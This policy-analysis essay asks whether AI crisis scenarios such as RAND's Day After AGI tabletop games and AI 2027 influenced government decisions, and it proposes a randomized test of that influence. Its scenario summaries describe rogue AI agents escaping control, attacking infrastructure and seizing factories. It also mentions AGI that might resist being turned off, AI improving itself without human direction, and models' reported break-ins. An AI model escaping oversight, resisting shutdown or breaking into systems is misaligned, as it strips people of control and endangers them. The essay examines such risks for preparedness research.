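Most officials who encounter an AI scenario read it as a document. RAND has also turned AI scenarios into games in which players advise a president, and its reports detail what the players recommended. It is much harder to link later government actions to these games or to a published scenario.

### How a Day After AGI game works

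Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain the format of the series, which RAND calls Day After AGI. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without having to prepare. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The story takes place 12 to 18 months ahead, so players can assume that politics and technical weaknesses are much as they are today. The game has two turns:

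1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis. They ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and agree on advice for the president.
2. The crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction. After another briefing, the players advise the president again and reconsider their first answers.

Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record the conversation, and RAND analysts compare the notes from different runs. In October 2025, Rich Girven of the RAND team counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each run had about 13 players on average.

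### What the players advised

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun to take over factories.

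The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in places like the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A president can't mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so the players badly wanted a fast way to identify the attacker. They also asked for backups for critical infrastructure, a back channel to Beijing, ways to shut down particular machines, and ways to attack the agents, ranging from isolating a data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

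Some of this was predictable, since players who face an unexplained attack will ask who did it. Some results were also predictable in a scenario where an AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 participants in the scenario's ten runs gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Such results don't show that surveillance is a better use of money than preparing for a danger the scenario left out. It is more useful to know from the attack exercise that the best responses to different attackers conflict, and that players thought some measures, such as isolating suspect data centers, made sense whoever was responsible.

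All four Robot Insurgency groups discussed who was responsible, worried about further attacks and doubted that the government could shut down the right machines. Two groups discussed how to guide the public but did not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. In the second turn, every group recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and other countries, but only one pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the communication networks this required. This is a strong argument for running a scenario several times, because a single run would probably have missed the problem.

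The groups also had very different members:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government in these roles, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. Smith and colleagues don't say which run produced each of the less common ideas, so readers can't tell whether experienced officials gave different advice from junior analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and its analysts inferred some of the players' needs from the discussion.

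RAND ran another scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis that begins when US intelligence reports that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks for government support. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and discussed giving AI companies access to classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims about AI and to have a framework for working with the companies. But they disagreed about the main danger. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American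 advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

These reports are good evidence of what people advise during a two-hour game, when they do not have to find the money or defend the decision to Congress. A former deputy secretary might recommend a back channel to Beijing during the game and never mention it again. A current official might be convinced of the idea but lack the authority to carry it out. Some officials discussed scenarios in the games, but the decision they were advising on was invented. RAND designed the games to find gaps in American preparedness and did not try to measure their effect on policy.

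### Planning for the worst

RAND's case for the games depends on the idea that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly in advance, so policy will probably develop through crises. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue more broadly that leaders should prepare now for severe AI crises whether or not they expect AI to advance quickly, because steps that look unnecessary today may seem obvious in hindsight. They point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. Officials could see many of the underlying trends but mostly did not plan for the worst forms those trends might take.

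One problem with assuming the worst is that there are several worst cases, and preparing for one can make another more likely. A government that fears China will reach AGI first has a reason to race, but racing leaves less time to make AI safe. The players in Two Moonshots disagreed over this tradeoff, so telling them to assume the worst would not have settled the argument. Chorev and Predd also choose their examples from shocks that happened, but officials who prepared for every trend at its worst would spend a lot on crises that never came.

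The argument is much stronger for plans than for large commitments. A government can write one plan for a Chinese cyberattack and another for a rogue AI, and pay for measures that help in either case, such as backup communications. But it needs some view of how likely each crisis is before it builds a force for one of them or gives up a lead in AI. Predd co-wrote the reports on Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots, so the games and the article are not independent support for the same approach.

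### Looking for traces in real decisions

Governments have made several decisions about advanced AI since these scenarios appeared. For each one, the table below gives the highest step on the ladder of impact that public evidence supports.

| Case | Does an official document cite a scenario? | Highest step | What else could explain the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's 2025 workshop | No policy document known | 3 (deliberation), in the workshop itself | No decision to explain yet |
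| Vice President JD Vance and *AI 2027* | No, he mentioned it in an interview | 2 (citation) | No decision to explain yet |
| The Pentagon's AI futures committee | No, the law cites none | None | Testimony, lobbying and rivalry with China |
| The US order of June 2026 | None established | None | Concern about AI models' hacking abilities |
| Britain's call of November 2026 | None established | None | Security incidents and faster AI research |

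**Canada.** The Canadian government was more involved in the scenario work than the American government because it co-hosted the workshop. Officials and other participants received a background paper on the scenarios beforehand and could comment on the draft report. Their participation is enough for the third step, but only within the workshop. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that the final report does not necessarily reflect the views of the participants' organizations, so it can't be treated as Canadian policy or a government response.

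The report's main recommendation, that governments start preparing now, would also be hard to trace, since almost any new AI program would fit. A better test would be its more specific recommendation that no one anywhere develop AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. If Ottawa adopted that position in similar words, the workshop would be a plausible source.

Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read a paper by one of Douthat's guests, which Axios identifies as *AI 2027*. Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might keep going and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

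Readers disagree about what Vance's answer shows. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an online exchange, the critic SE Gyges argues that the scenario spent so much of its plot on the race with China that people took it as a warning about losing that race. Gyges thinks that if the scenario was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it failed completely. Another participant considers it a great success that a vice president did not dismiss a pause outright. Both could be right, but neither knows what Vance would have answered before he read the scenario. He may already have held the same views on China, in which case the scenario changed nothing.

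Officials who pay attention to a scenario can also turn against it. Marcus, a longtime critic of *AI 2027*, writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan reacted angrily when one of the scenario's creators moved the expected date back. This is Marcus's reading of the reaction, but it suggests that exact dates, which make a scenario memorable, also give officials an easy reason to dismiss it later. When the *AI 2027* team proposed delaying superintelligence, team member Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending good policy even to an audience that would probably not listen.

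*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defense act, gave the Pentagon a place to use AI scenarios by requiring the defense secretary to set up a committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must analyze where AI is heading over several time horizons, including toward AGI, study what adversaries may do with AI, and develop a strategy for adopting it safely. Its co-chairs, the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also lead the new board that recommends funding for the military's main operational problems, so a good scenario could reach people with influence over the budget.

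The law does not mention any scenario or exercise, and its history suggests other origins. In March, before *AI 2027* came out, The Washington Times (2025) reported that a RAND witness had warned lawmakers about AGI that might resist being turned off. The lawmakers had also met privately with Cyber Command and two other defense organizations. By July 31, a senator had introduced *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025), which called for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". RAND did not publish its first reports on the games until October, so they cannot have inspired the bill, although someone who had played the games in the spring could have passed on an idea.

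Lobbying and competition with China may also have helped the provision pass. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group ARI lists the committee among its successes. DefenseScoop reported in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) that lawmakers had American adversaries in mind when they drafted the bill. RAND may have influenced Congress through its testimony, but that would be the influence of an expert witness, not of a scenario set.

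The executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026 is the decision that most resembles the players' advice. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with AI developers before the developers release their most advanced models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The period of early access is up to 30 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The Two Moonshots players had asked for a framework for working with AI companies, and the Robot Insurgency players wanted the government to be able to analyze AI models quickly.

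But early access had other obvious sources. A similar arrangement with Britain appeared in the plot of *AI 2027*, published before RAND's reports. A more immediate reason to act was the growing attention to what the newest models could do in cyberspace, which preceded the order, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spent recent months discussing possible threats with developers.

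The best-known security incidents of 2026 cannot explain the order, because Anthropic did not begin to disclose its models' break-ins until July 30, but they could explain later decisions. In June, within two weeks of the order, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. This also gives some reason to doubt that the government was working from plans like those the players wanted. With a tested playbook, it would probably have managed the ban better, although officials can also ignore a playbook they have.

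On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office set out plans for an agreement covering human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks.

The British government has used AI scenarios, at least abroad. Its AI Security Institute helped develop exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each for 15 to 20 senior officials. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that the officials faced a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional model that their own government had backed. In the second turn, anyone could download a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.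 The players wanted independent experts to evaluate AI risks, more information from developers, and international arrangements that could take effect quickly.

These wishes overlap with Burnham's proposals, but the players were not British officials, and many people who have never played such a game want independent checks on AI. Britain also had a real case to consider, because the institute had published its investigation of the malicious-code test in October. Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. That possibility is central to *AI 2027*, but AI companies were by then publishing figures on how much of their own research their models could do. Events in 2026 therefore explain Burnham's position better than any particular scenario does, though officials who had already thought through such scenarios may have understood the events faster.

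### What the public cannot see

None of these cases provides public evidence of the fourth step, a changed choice. The records that would show a change are mostly secret or do not exist yet, so the lack of public evidence counts less against scenarios than it otherwise would. RAND does not name its players. The Canadian workshop used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Trump administration reportedly finished the framework for early access in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

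The reports are also recent. RAND's first report on the games came out less than eight months before the June order, and the Canadian report appeared only in 2026. But secrecy and short timelines are not evidence that scenarios influenced decisions either, because the public record would look much the same if they had changed nothing.

The deputy defense secretary must report to Congress on the Pentagon committee's findings by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. It is unclear from public sources whether the committee met its April deadline. The report could provide evidence that the games influenced the committee if it includes unusual ideas from them. For example, Robot Insurgency players suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and other networked machines. A recommendation for those switches would be stronger evidence of the games' influence than another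 call for information from AI companies.

### Measuring the next exercise

RAND's games are well suited to a proper test, because each takes only two hours and RAND has already run dozens. A government that planned another series could learn much more from it by adding a few steps:

1. **Choose a real decision and record preferences.** The government picks a choice it has to make within a year, such as how to spend $500 million on AI security. Before receiving any material, each official privately divides the money among the same options. These might include testing AI models, building backup communications and buying AI for cyberdefense. Someone outside the office keeps the dated answers.
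2. **Assign the sessions at random.** Half of the groups play the game. The other half get a plain briefing with the same facts about AI and the same options, but no story or roles. Both kinds of session last two hours and include the same amount of discussion.
3. **Ask again.** Officials divide the money immediately afterward and once more three months later, to show whether any effect lasts.
4. **Check the decisions after a year.** A reviewer who does not know which ideas came from the games looks for them in budgets, orders and plans.

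The analysis has to account for people in the same room influencing one another. Suppose 24 groups of 12 officials take part, half in games and half in briefings. If members of a group are only slightly more alike in their answers than officials in general (a correlation of 0.1), each group provides about as much information as six independent people. The test would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support for backup communications from 40 to 65 percent, but would probably miss a rise from 40 to 50 percent. It would need 288 officials, more than twice the number of people who played Viral Uplift, so a smaller country might have to join with allies or settle for detecting only very large effects.

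This comparison would show how the game changed individuals' preferences, but a government makes only one final decision about the money. To study that decision, the reviewer could list the ideas that came up only in the games and those that came up only in the briefings, say 20 of each. If the government adopts eight of the game ideas and two of the briefing ideas within a year, the games probably contributed something. If it adopts five of each, a cheaper briefing might have done just as well. The reviewer would also check whether each idea was already in a budget request before the sessions and how hard it was to carry out, since an easy idea is more likely to be adopted wherever it came from.

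A major AI incident during the year would not ruin the experiment. Officials who had played might respond to it differently from the others, which is the effect Wack hoped for at Shell and could never measure. But officials in different groups will talk to one another, which would make the games look less effective than they were. Assigning whole offices to one kind of session would reduce this problem. If the decision is classified, the government could keep the ideas secret and publish only how many it adopted from each list.
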